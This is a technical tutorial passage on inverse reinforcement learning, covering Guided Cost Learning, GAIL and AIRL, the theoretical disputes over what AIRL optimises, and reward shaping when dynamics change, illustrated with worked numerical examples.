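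4. **Update the reward.** Draw a small batch of demonstrations and a small batch of samples, add the demonstrations to the samples, compute the weighted gradient and adjust the network. Repeat this many times.
5. **Improve the sampler.** Take one limited step towards higher reward and entropy under the new reward, then return to step 2.

Because the reward update sits inside the policy training, the whole procedure takes about as many robot trials as learning one policy.

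Step 4 needs a density for samples that come from several different samplers. Finn and colleagues divide by the average density over all k samplers used so far:

wⱼ = exp(r(τⱼ)) / [(1/k) Σ q_κ(τⱼ)]

These are called **fusion weights**. The density of the demonstrations is unknown, so Finn and colleagues estimate it by fitting a Gaussian to them.

In the three-route example, recorded trips use the routes in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. Replacing half of the twenty samples with recorded trips raises the average density of route 1 to (0.70 + 0.02)/2 = 0.36, so its weight falls from 17.3 to 0.96. The chance of missing the route completely drops from 67% to about one in 200,000, and the typical error in the estimate of Z falls from 0.54 to 0.06.

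For step 5, Finn and colleagues used an earlier method by Levine and Abbeel. It fits a separate model for each time step to the latest samples, treating the next state as a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. Standard formulas then give the best controller for that approximation. Because the approximation holds only near the data, a limit on the KL divergence keeps the new controller close to the old one. The limit also stops the sampler from optimizing too heavily for an early, inaccurate reward. Guided Cost Learning therefore learns a local model of the dynamics, which it uses only to improve its policy.

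Finn and colleagues tested the weights and the entropy term on a problem with a known answer. They took 40 demonstrations from known Gaussian distributions over the movements of a point mass, then measured the KL divergence between the learned and true distributions over 100 time steps. The divergence was 231 with the true density of the demonstrations and 273 with a Gaussian estimate of it, so using the estimate did little harm. Without the weights, the average movement was still right but its spread was much too large. Without the entropy term, the average was again right but the policy had no spread, so all four versions would have passed a test of the average movement alone.

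### The reward network and its two penalties

The reward in these experiments was a neural network with a fixed outer form:

r(s,a) = −‖A·y(s) + b‖² − w_a‖a‖²

The network computes y(s), a list of 20 or 100 learned features, and training also sets A and b. Finn and colleagues set w_a, the penalty on motor effort, by hand. In the simulated tasks, the networks had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters and were trained on about 20 to 40 demonstrations.

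With so few demonstrations, a network of this size can explain them with a reward that jumps about wildly from one moment to the next. The usual penalty on the size of the parameters does little to prevent this, because some parameters affect the reward far more than others. Finn and colleagues instead penalise the behaviour of the reward along a trajectory. Their first penalty, which applies to demonstrations and samples alike, favours a reward that changes at a constant rate:

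Σ [(r(sₜ₊₁) − r(sₜ)) − (r(sₜ) − r(sₜ₋₁))]²

Rewards of −5, −4 and −3 at successive steps have a penalty of zero. For −5, −1 and −3, the changes are +4 and −2, and the penalty is 36.

The second penalty applies only to demonstrations, in tasks that consist of reaching a goal. It is meant to make the reward rise steadily as the demonstrator gets closer:

Σ [max(0, r(sₜ₋₁) − r(sₜ) − 1)]²

As printed, the formula penalises the reward only when it falls by more than 1 in a single step. Replacing −1 with +1 would make it enforce a rise, as the paper's text describes, by penalising every step on which the reward does not rise by at least 1.

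In tests on simulated reaching and peg insertion, the first penalty improved performance in all four settings, and without it the robot failed to get the peg into the hole. The second penalty helped in three of the four. Both penalties are based on assumptions about what a reward looks like. The second assumption would be wrong for a task such as parallel parking, where the driver has to move away from the space before backing into it.

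### Simulated tasks

Finn and colleagues compared their method with relative entropy and path integral inverse reinforcement learning on three tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: steering a point around obstacles in a plane, reaching past obstacles with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-joint arm. The peg task has 26 state dimensions and involves contact between the peg and the table. To make the comparison fair, they gave the two older methods the same kind of neural reward as their own. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on a known reward.

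Guided Cost Learning generally came closer to the target, and its advantage was greatest on the harder tasks. More samples mostly didn't help the older methods, since the extra samples all came from the same distribution. These results are good evidence for adapting the sampler but weaker evidence about the learned reward, because the score for Guided Cost Learning measures the policy trained together with that reward.

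### Plates and almonds

The researchers then used one of the seven-joint arms of a PR2, a two-armed research robot. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently into a specific slot of a dish rack. In the other, it had to pour almonds from one cup into another, using its camera to find the second cup. A person gave 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task by guiding the arm by hand. Each attempt lasted five seconds.

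Guided Cost Learning was compared with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the better of the two older methods in simulation. The table gives two scores for Guided Cost Learning, one for the policy trained along with the reward and one for a new policy trained on the finished reward.

| Task and reward | Relative entropy | Guided Cost Learning, its own policy | Guided Cost Learning, new policy |
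|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | – |

The dish task counts as a success if the plate ended up unbroken in the right slot. The pouring figure is the share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup, averaged over two cup positions. The "affine" reward has the same outer form but uses the raw measurements instead of learned features, and it failed completely.

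Learning the reward for the dish task took 90 trials, or seven and a half minutes of robot movement. Pouring took 75 trials for one cup position and 130 for the other. When Finn and colleagues tried to write a reward for the dish task by hand, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate.

On the dish task, the learned reward passed a retraining test that included new target positions. On the pouring task, it largely failed, although the policy trained alongside it did well. Finn and colleagues suggest that training on a new cup position exposes the algorithm to more of the task's variation, which improves the reward for that position.

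The feedback between sampler and reward probably matters too. Suppose the network wrongly gives a high reward for tilting the cup early. During joint training, the sampler tries this, its trajectories join the pool, and the next update lowers their reward. A new policy trained on the frozen reward can also learn to tilt the cup early, but there are no more updates to correct the reward. Joint training also begins near the demonstrations and moves in small steps, so the policy seldom reaches regions where the reward is wrong.

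Finn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They say the rewards for their harder tasks explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. That advice works if the goal is a robot that pours almonds, but it is of little use to someone who wants to apply the reward elsewhere. Their experiments did not test whether the rewards transfer.

The phrase "no hand-designed features" also needs qualification. For the dish task, the network received the position of the gripper relative to the target slot, so the relevant information had already been selected. For pouring, the researchers first trained a separate network on 3,000 images from the demonstrations to pick out points in the camera image, then kept a few of those points. They tried to learn a reward directly from pixels and failed. They also supplied the penalty on motor effort, the two assumptions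 about how rewards change over time, and an initial controller fitted to the demonstrations.

### What later work changed

These results are from 2016, and few people would now use the original algorithm. The most influential change came that year, when Finn, Christiano and colleagues showed that Guided Cost Learning is equivalent to training a particular kind of classifier to tell demonstrations from samples. Other researchers have kept the sampled likelihood and replaced the sampler or the weights.

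*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) returns to linear rewards and known dynamics. The 2013 path integral paper, which Righetti also co-wrote, sampled only near the demonstration. The new paper criticises this because such samples may give too little information about the rest of the task. Its method uses an optimal control solver to compute the best trajectory under the current reward and adds it to the samples, much as Aghasadeghi and Bretl had done. After each proposed change of weights, the solver plans again, and the method accepts the change only if the new plan is closer to the demonstration in its features or its total reward. Otherwise, it tries a change a quarter as large. The fitting loop therefore includes a small retraining test that uses the demonstration in place of the true reward.

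On three simulated obstacle courses, this method converged in six, two and two rounds, using only the latest planned trajectory as its sample in each round. The point mass still avoided the obstacles from new starting positions. A path integral method that sampled near the demonstration never learned to avoid them. The new method failed without the acceptance test.

Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt Guided Cost Learning to a learner that watches an opponent and has to update its estimate of the opponent's reward as each observation arrives. The obstacle is the term log Σ w, which ties all the samples together. They replace it with an upper bound, the average of log w plus a constant. What remains of the objective is a simple difference between the average reward of the demonstrations and that of the samples:

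(1/N) Σ [r(τᵢ, demonstrated) − r(τᵢ, sampled)]

This expression has no importance weights. With each new observation, the algorithm draws one sample and makes one update,

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + Pᵢ · (∇r(demonstrated) − ∇r(sampled))

where the matrix Pᵢ sets the size of the step in each direction. It comes from the second derivatives of the reward, in the manner of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. The algorithm then improves the sampler and waits for the next observation.

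The bound is a weak justification by itself. If the total reward of a trajectory can vary by 100, the constant is at least 98.6, so we can infer little about the likelihood from a good value of the bound. Maximum causal entropy justifies the method better, because the difference of averages is the exact gradient whenever the sampler is soft-optimal for the current reward. When the sampler isn't soft-optimal, nothing corrects the mismatch. If the 2% sampler were held fixed, the gradient for rough segments would be 1.40 − 2.47 = −1.07 at every θ, and the weight would fall forever. The method therefore depends on a sampler that adapts quickly.

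For that, Ghanem and colleagues used model predictive path integral control, a planner that simulates hundreds or thousands of action sequences at each step and combines the best. They gave every competing method the same planner, a single demonstration without its actions, and a network with two layers of 16 units. The scores below are averaged over all training episodes and scaled so that the demonstrator scores 1.

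| Task | Guided Cost Learning | Best of four other methods | Recursive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.23 | −0.32 | 0.50 |
| Hopper | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In another test, a simulated target had to learn the reward of the radar chasing it. The recursive method scored 925 by the radar's true reward, compared with 423 for Guided Cost Learning. The planner recomputes its actions from the current reward, so these scores reflect the quality of the reward more directly than a long-trained policy's score would. However, they were still measured under the original dynamics, and averaging them over all episodes favours a method that learns quickly, even if a slower one would eventually catch up. Guided Cost Learning was also run with a borrowed planner and one demonstration, which is far from the setting it was designed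 for.

The number of entries in the matrix Pᵢ is the square of the number of parameters. The 16,000-parameter network for peg insertion would need 256 million entries, and computing them after every observation would be slow. Ghanem and colleagues propose standard approximations for larger networks but have not yet tried them. They believe their method is the first to learn a neural reward online, although *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already set out to update both a reward and a policy at every step of an unfinished trajectory. The loss in the 2024 paper combines the log-probability of the latest action with a penalty for moving the parameters away from a reference value.

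## AIRL and the adversarial form of the problem

Guided Cost Learning alternates between updating a reward and updating a sampler. Generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, train in a very similar way. Two papers from 2016 worked out the connection in different ways, and a year later adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) turned it into a practical algorithm.

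### Generators and discriminators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images. The **discriminator**, D(x), estimates the probability that x is real data and not the generator's work. Training the discriminator is ordinary classification. On an equal mixture of real and generated samples, it minimises

−E_data[log D(x)] − E_gen[log(1 − D(x))]

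while the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. If the data have density p and the generator has density q, the best possible discriminator is D = p/(p + q). A sample that is three times as likely under p as under q gets 0.75. Once the generator matches the data, the best discriminator outputs ½ for everything. With most generators nobody can compute q, so the discriminator has to learn the whole ratio from samples.

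### Putting the reward inside the discriminator

In reinforcement learning the generator is a policy, and the learner can compute the probability of every action the policy takes. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn and colleagues use this to build a discriminator that has to learn only half of the ratio. They fill in the sampler's known density q(τ) and replace the unknown p with the maximum-entropy model:

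D(τ) = p_θ(τ) / (p_θ(τ) + q(τ)), where p_θ(τ) = exp(r(τ))/Z

Here Z is a single number that the classifier learns along with the reward. A standard classifier passes a score x through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and this one differs only in using x = r(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). If outcomes are random, the transition probabilities appear in both p_θ and q and cancel, as they did in the importance weights.

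Training this classifier carries out both halves of Guided Cost Learning. Let μ be the equal mixture of demonstrations and samples, and let μ̃ = ½p_θ + ½q be the model's estimate of the density of μ.

1. **The partition function.** Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to Z to zero gives Z = E_μ[exp(r(τ))/μ̃(τ)]. This is the importance-weighted estimate of Z from the mixed pool of demonstrations and samples, with the current model standing in for the demonstrator's unknown density.
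2. **The reward.** Improving the classifier moves θ along E_demo[∇r] − E_μ[(p_θ/μ̃) ∇r], which is the weighted gradient of Guided Cost Learning.
3. **The policy.** The generator maximises log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to r(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). Its average over the sampler's trajectories is E_q[r(τ)] + H(q) − log Z, and since Z is fixed during this step, the policy maximises expected reward plus entropy.

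The example of the three routes to the hospital shows what the policy receives with the fitted model and the poor sampler, which uses the best route on only 2% of trips.

| Route | Model p_θ | Sampler q | D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.33 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.14 | −1.8 |

A trip on route 1 is almost certainly a demonstration, so the policy gets a large positive signal for taking it. The signal shrinks as the policy improves. When the policy takes route 1 half the time, the signal is 0.3. At 90% it is −0.3, which pulls the policy back towards the model's 68%. When the policy matches the model, the signal is zero on every route.

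The final signal is the same for all routes, but the reward still differs between them. Since r(τ) = log q(τ) + log Z at that point, the reward of route 1 exceeds that of route 2 by log(0.68/0.24), or about 1.06, the fitted penalty for one rough segment. If the reward is flexible enough to fit the demonstrations exactly, the best discriminator has p_θ equal to the demonstrator's distribution, whatever the sampler does. Finn and colleagues suggest that this independence could make training much more stable, but their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test this.

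### GAIL, which gives up the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016) reached the same kind of algorithm in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL) by asking why someone who only wants a good imitation should learn a reward at all.

Their argument uses the **occupancy measure**, ρ(s,a), which is how often a policy takes action a in state s, discounted over time. These are the visit frequencies computed in the forward pass of the exact fit, where they were written D(s,a). From here on, D is a discriminator. The expected return is Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a), and each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, π(a|s) = ρ(s,a)/Σ ρ(s,a').

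Ho and Ermon consider maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the reward, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned reward. They prove that the final policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. This is feature matching with a separate feature for every state-action pair, and the learned rewards are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints. One can therefore match the occupancy measure directly, without learning a reward.

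Exact matching doesn't work with real data, because a few recordings leave almost every pair with a count of zero and the policy would have to avoid them all. Ho and Ermon therefore minimise a distance between the two occupancy measures. They choose the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, because a GAN's discriminator estimates it. The policy minimises

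JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π)

where λ sets the weight on entropy. In practice a discriminator D(s,a) learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's, and the policy improves with −log(1 − D(s,a)) as its reward. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round.) The policy updates use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

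GAIL imitated very well in Ho and Ermon's tests on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder locomotion tasks it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On a 3D humanoid it matched the demonstrator with every dataset, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed less data on one task, reaching with a two-jointed arm. GAIL needs few demonstrations, but it took about as many simulator steps as training the demonstrator from the true reward.

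GAIL's discriminator is unrestricted. It learns the whole ratio ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π) without using the policy's action probabilities, so training doesn't produce a reusable reward. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, D is ½ at every step and the reward is a constant 0.69. In a task of fixed length, all policies earn the same total under this reward, so it can't be used to train a new one.

Stopping training earlier doesn't help. Suppose the policy currently takes the three routes in shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, while the recorded shares are 70%, 20% and 10%. The best unrestricted D for these routes is then 0.44, 0.80 and 0.67. D is higher for both rougher routes than for the smooth one because the policy uses them too little. That is the right correction for this policy, but a new policy trained on the frozen D would always take route 2. Ho and Ermon therefore describe the discriminator as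 a "local cost function". Finn and colleagues draw a similar contrast with their own version, which uses the generator's density. Without that density, they explain, the reward stays implicit in the discriminator and can't be extracted.

### From whole trajectories to single steps

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) wanted to match GAIL's performance while also learning a reward function that could be reused. They first implemented Finn and colleagues' trajectory discriminator, which nobody had reported running, and named it GAN-GCL. It learned very poorly, which they attribute to the high variance of working with whole trajectories.

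The variance comes from log q(τ), which is a sum over every step. Suppose the log-probabilities of the policy's actions are independent across steps, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 100 steps the sum has a standard deviation of 3, and a difference of 3 changes the discriminator's odds by a factor of 20. For a single step, a difference of 0.3 changes them by a factor of 1.35. A trajectory discriminator's output is therefore often close to 0 or 1 for reasons that have little to do with the reward. It also has fewer examples to learn from, since fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each provide 50 positive examples for a trajectory discriminator and 50,000 for a single-step one. Fu and colleagues found that the trajectory version overfits easily and gives the policy a poor signal.

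AIRL therefore judges one step at a time:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

where f is a neural network and π(a|s) is the current policy's probability for the action, which the program computes and fills in.

Moving from whole trajectories to single steps changes two things. First, Z disappears. It was one number for whole trajectories, but the normalising sum for a single step depends on the state, so f has to learn it as part of its output. Second, the formula no longer accounts for how often each state is visited, which causes most of the later argument about AIRL. The probability that a step belongs to the demonstrator depends on how often the demonstrator visits the state as well as on the action taken there. For a trajectory, the policy's density accounts for how it reached each state, but the single-step formula includes only the action probability π(a|s). It therefore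 assumes that the policy visits each state as often as the demonstrator does.

### The training loop

AIRL starts with a set of demonstrations, an untrained policy and an untrained f, and repeats four steps.

1. **Collect trajectories.** Run the current policy in the environment or a simulator.
2. **Train the discriminator.** Fit D by logistic regression, with the demonstrator's steps as positive examples and the policy's steps as negative ones. Only f has parameters to adjust.
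3. **Compute the policy's reward.** For each step this is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s,a) − log π(a|s).
4. **Improve the policy.** Take a policy update on that reward with any reinforcement learning method. Fu and colleagues used TRPO.

At one point the paper prints the reward in step 3 with its sign reversed, which would train the policy to be as easy as possible to detect. The algorithm box and the appendix give the correct sign.

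The loop needs no explicit importance weights, planner, or transition probabilities, but because of step 1 it cannot run on recorded data alone. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls AIRL fundamentally an online method because every discriminator update needs samples from the current policy.

Fu and colleagues keep samples from the previous 20 rounds as negative examples in both AIRL and GAN-GCL. A discriminator trained only on the latest policy's samples can lose its ability to detect earlier policies' mistakes, and the final f would then be hard to train a new policy on. Keeping older samples reduces this problem, but the negative examples then come from several policies, while the formula for D contains only the current π.

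### What f converges to

If training reaches the ideal end point, the value of f follows in three steps. By the standard GAN result, the policy then equals the demonstrator's policy π_E, and D is ½ everywhere. Setting D to ½ in AIRL's formula gives exp(f(s,a)) = π_E(a|s), so f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s). If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, then π_E(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), and therefore

f(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

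This difference is the **advantage**, which measures how good an action is compared with the value of the state. It equals the true reward plus a shaping term, with V as the shaping function.

The station map shows how much the advantage can differ from the reward. Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal for a reward of −1.06 per rough segment.

| Road | Rough segments | True reward | f at convergence |
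|---|---|---|---|
| Station to hospital, direct | 1 | −1.06 | −0.38 |
| Station to junction | 1 | −1.06 | −1.15 |
| Junction to hospital, smoother | 1 | −1.06 | −0.30 |
| Junction to hospital, rougher | 2 | −2.12 | −1.36 |

The first three roads are equally rough, but f gives them very different scores because each score depends on the other roads on the map. The road to the junction scores badly because most drivers leaving the station take the direct route, and the smoother road beyond the junction scores well because the only alternative there is worse. Adding f along each route gives −0.38, −1.44 and −2.50, which differ by 1.06 per rough segment, so the ranking of complete routes is right.

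Is log π_E a reward in any useful sense? Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it is a valid solution of the maximum-entropy problem. A new policy trained on it with the usual entropy bonus maximises

E_π[Σ γᵗ (log π_E(aₜ|sₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ))]

which is minus the discounted KL divergence between the two policies' action choices, added up over the states the new policy visits. The maximum is zero, and the new policy reaches it by copying π_E. A perfectly converged f would therefore pass a retraining test. But the transition probabilities play no part in this argument, so the new policy would copy the demonstrator's actions in any environment, even one where those actions no longer work.

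This form of AIRL also recovers only what a perfect imitation already contains, since the logarithm of a fully converged GAIL policy gives the same reward. Fu and colleagues describe the single-step version as efficient for imitation but less desirable for learning rewards, and go on to split f into a reward term and a shaping term for use under changed dynamics.

The result also depends on ideal conditions. According to the lecture note, the discriminator must be flexible enough to represent the best possible classifier. The demonstrator must also be soft-optimal, and the policy must match the demonstrator exactly. No training example constrains f in states that neither the demonstrator nor the policy visits, so its value there is arbitrary.

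### The imitation benchmark

Fu and colleagues compared the methods on four standard simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, and moving a four-legged "ant", a swimmer and a two-legged "half-cheetah". For each task, a TRPO policy trained on the true reward supplied 50 demonstrations. The scores are true returns averaged over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Demonstrator | AIRL | AIRL, state-only reward | GAIL | GAN-GCL |
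|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −226.0 | −261.5 |
| Ant | 1537.9 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1358.7 | 460.6 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 140.2 | −10.6 |
| Half-cheetah | 1811.2 | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1642.8 | −670.7 |

AIRL scored higher than GAIL on two tasks and lower on two, and Fu and colleagues call the difference negligible. They take this as evidence against the belief that learning a reward is an inefficient way to imitate. On the half-cheetah, AIRL slightly exceeded the demonstrator. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowered the score slightly on the swimmer but halved it on the half-cheetah.

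GAN-GCL worked only on the pendulum. On the swimmer it scored about the same as random actions (−11.5). These results are good evidence for judging single steps rather than whole trajectories, since all the methods had the same number of samples. They are weaker evidence against the original Guided Cost Learning, which had a different policy optimiser and a more constrained reward.

Each of these scores measures the policy that trained alongside the discriminator, in the environment where it trained, so none of them tests a learned reward. Fu and colleagues compare this evaluation to "testing on the training set". GAIL does equally well even though it has no usable reward.

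Other groups have found AIRL harder to train. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, reimplemented it with a newer reinforcement learning method and a state-only reward. They report that it performed poorly even after extensive tuning, and cite two other papers with similar findings. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, trained a version of AIRL effectively, but their version has an unrestricted discriminator and keeps only AIRL's formula for the policy's reward.

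### What does AIRL optimise?

Fu and colleagues derive AIRL from maximum causal entropy, and later papers often repeat the conclusion without its conditions. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, states that the discriminator's objective "aligns precisely with learning the reward function". Three other analyses dispute or qualify that claim.

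The original derivation differentiates the discriminator's objective. With μ again the equal mixture of the demonstrator's and the policy's steps, improving the discriminator moves f along

E_demo[Σ ∇f] − E_μ[Σ w ∇f], where w = exp(f) / (½exp(f) + ½π)

The factor w looks like an importance weight. If the policy is soft-optimal for the current f, so that π = exp(f), then w is 1 at every step and the expression reduces to ½(E_demo[Σ ∇f] − E_π[Σ ∇f]), half the maximum-entropy gradient with f as the reward. Fu and colleagues state that the match holds when the policy maximises its objective.

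Gleave and Toyer turn this into a theorem with four conditions: the dynamics are deterministic, there is no discounting, f is already the advantage for some reward r_θ, and the policy is soft-optimal for that reward. Under those conditions, improving the discriminator is equivalent to raising the likelihood of the demonstrations. They add that f is not guaranteed to be an advantage at any point during training. They think the theorem helps explain why AIRL often works, but doesn't prove that AIRL converges.

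The condition on discounting comes from the shaping term. An advantage has the form r(s,a) + γV(s') − V(s). With γ = 1, summing this along a trajectory cancels every V except the first and the last, so the gradient of Σ f differs from that of Σ r only by terms that are the same for the policy and the demonstrator. With γ = 0.99, each intermediate state contributes −0.01 · V(s), so the total depends on which states the trajectory passes through. Weighting step t by γᵗ in the discriminator's loss would restore the cancellation, but the published loss has no such weights. Practitioners still routinely use AIRL on discounted problems.

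Ni and colleagues make a stronger objection in an appendix. They argue that w is a biased importance weight, because its denominator assumes that exp(f) describes the demonstrator's behaviour. The weights are correct only if exp(f), the demonstrator's policy, the soft-optimal policy for f and the current policy all coincide, which happens at the global optimum. They conclude that neither AIRL nor GAN-GCL is equivalent to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

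The three-route example shows the size of this bias for GAN-GCL. The maximum-likelihood value of the single weight θ is −1.06. If the sampler stays fixed at 2%, 49% and 49% and the discriminator trains to convergence on unlimited data, θ settles at −0.87, and the resulting model takes route 1 on 63% of trips instead of 68%. The error arises because one weight cannot reproduce the recorded shares, so the model's estimate of the demonstrator's density is wrong, which makes the importance weights wrong too. With a separate reward for each route, the discriminator would fit the recorded shares exactly under any sampler. The bias also shrinks as the sampler improves. If the sampler moves to the model with θ = −0.87 and the discriminator trains again, θ settles at −1.05.

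Ghasemipour and colleagues describe AIRL in terms of its effect on the policy. If the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), the policy's reward log D − log(1 − D) equals log ρ_E(s,a) − log ρ_π(s,a). Averaged over the policy's own steps, this reward is −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E). Improving the policy therefore reduces the reverse KL divergence from the demonstrator's occupancy measure, whereas GAIL reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Behavioural cloning minimises the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions, and compares only the actions in states the demonstrator visited.

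The direction of the divergence matters when the policy can't match the demonstrator exactly. For example, a demonstrator may pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, while the policy can only vary around one average path. The forward divergence heavily penalises missing either side, so the policy spreads over both and often hits the obstacle. The reverse divergence penalises going where the demonstrator doesn't, so the policy passes on only one side.

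Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how much the direction of the KL divergence explains the advantage of adversarial methods over behavioural cloning. They built a forward-KL counterpart of AIRL by changing only the policy's reward, and compared both with cloning. They conclude that adversarial methods do better mainly because they match the states the demonstrator visits, and that the direction of the divergence contributes less.

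Ni and colleagues reject the reverse-KL account for AIRL as Fu and colleagues defined it. Solving AIRL's formula for f at the optimal discriminator gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s))

The last term depends on the current policy, so f is not a fixed reward. On the station map, a demonstrator who follows the fitted model passes the junction on 32% of trips, while the poor sampler passes it on 98%. The best f for the smoother road beyond the junction is −1.42 while the policy behaves like that sampler, and rises to −0.30 when the policy matches the demonstrator. The road hasn't changed, but f is lower at first because it has to reduce how often the policy goes to the junction.

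Most of these accounts are compatible. Gleave and Toyer specify the conditions under which the original derivation holds, and Ni and colleagues describe what goes wrong when those conditions don't hold. The two directions of KL divergence are also compatible, because they apply to different parts of the method. Even in the trajectory version of Finn and colleagues, fitting the reward aims to minimise the forward divergence between the demonstrations and the model, while the policy minimises the reverse divergence between itself and the model. If the reward is flexible enough for the model to match the demonstrations, the policy is in effect minimising the reverse divergence from the demonstrator. Ghasemipour and colleagues present their result as an explanation of how AIRL solves the maximum-entropy problem, and Jeon and colleagues adopt it as such.

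Two descriptions of f conflict in the middle of training. If the discriminator is optimal in every round, the reverse-KL account describes the policy correctly, and f is a correction for that policy's current mistakes. If f is instead a steadily improving estimate of a fixed reward, the discriminator can't also be optimal against a policy that visits different states from the demonstrator. Both descriptions hold together only at the end point, where f is log π_E, and real training runs stop short of it.

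## Learning a reward that still works when the dynamics change

A fully converged AIRL reward, log π_E(a|s), is the true reward plus a shaping term. Shaping normally leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but under new dynamics this holds only if the term depends on the state the agent actually reaches.

### What shaping leaves unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the basic result in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

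r̂(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The optimal policy stays the same. To see why, add up the extra terms along a trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every Φ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The remainder depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change. If trips end, Φ must be zero at the end. Without knowledge of the dynamics, no other additive change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer show that shaping also preserves a soft-optimal policy, unlike rescaling the reward.

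AIRL's single-step f takes only a state and an action as input, so it encodes the next state that the action led to during training. If T(s,a) is that next state, then f(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(T(s,a)) − V(s). When the dynamics change and the action leads to a different state, the V terms no longer cancel along a trajectory, and Fu and colleagues show that the optimal policy can change.

### A fork with a blocked passage

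Suppose both passages at a fork lead to the exit, and a demonstrator goes left 95% of the time and right 5%. The converged reward is log 0.95 ≈ −0.05 for left and log 0.05 ≈ −3.0 for right. Inside the passages there is only one way to go, so the reward there is log 1 = 0.

Now a wall blocks the left passage, and an agent that goes left stays at the fork. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left forever gives a total discounted reward of −0.05/(1 − 0.9) ≈ −0.5, while turning right gives an immediate reward of −3.0, so the agent never turns right.

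An agent trained with an entropy bonus copies the 95/5 split instead, so it pushes at the wall 19 times on average before it turns. A more patient agent may avoid getting stuck, because at a discount factor of 0.99 pushing at the wall forever gives a return of −5.1, and turning right becomes the better choice. The reward is just as wrong as before, so one successful transfer test doesn't show that it is right.

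An ordinary reward could have produced this behaviour. Suppose the reward per step is −1 at the fork and in the left passage, and −4.27 in the right passage, which is steep. A soft-optimal demonstrator with γ = 0.9 then goes left 95% of the time. With the left passage blocked, waiting at the fork forever gives a discounted return of −10, while turning right gives −1 − 0.9 × 4.27 ≈ −4.8, so an agent trained on the true reward turns right.

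### Splitting the reward from the shaping

AIRL's remedy is to give the discriminator two networks and let one of them absorb the shaping:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The training loop stays the same. Afterwards one keeps g, the reward, and trains new policies on it without h. (The general version also lets g depend on the action, but the guarantees need a state-only g.)

The ideal h equals the value function V, which is −1.85 at the fork, −1 in the left passage and −4.27 in the right one. With the true costs in g, going left scores −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 1.85 = −0.05, and going right scores −1 + 0.9 × (−4.27) + 1.85 = −2.99. The discriminator fits the same data as before, but g now contains the costs of 1, 1 and 4.27 separately.

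Fu and colleagues prove two theorems for a true reward that depends only on the state. First, if the training dynamics are "decomposable" and a learned state-only reward explains the demonstrator's policy in the training environment, that reward gives the right optimal policy under all dynamics. Second, only a state-only reward can do this.

A small example proves the second theorem. From state S, an agent can go to A, where the reward is +1, or to B, where it is −1, and then it returns to S. Assigning these rewards to the actions that lead to A and B, instead of to the states, doesn't change the best policy. But if the two actions swap destinations, an agent trained on the action-based reward will go to B every time.

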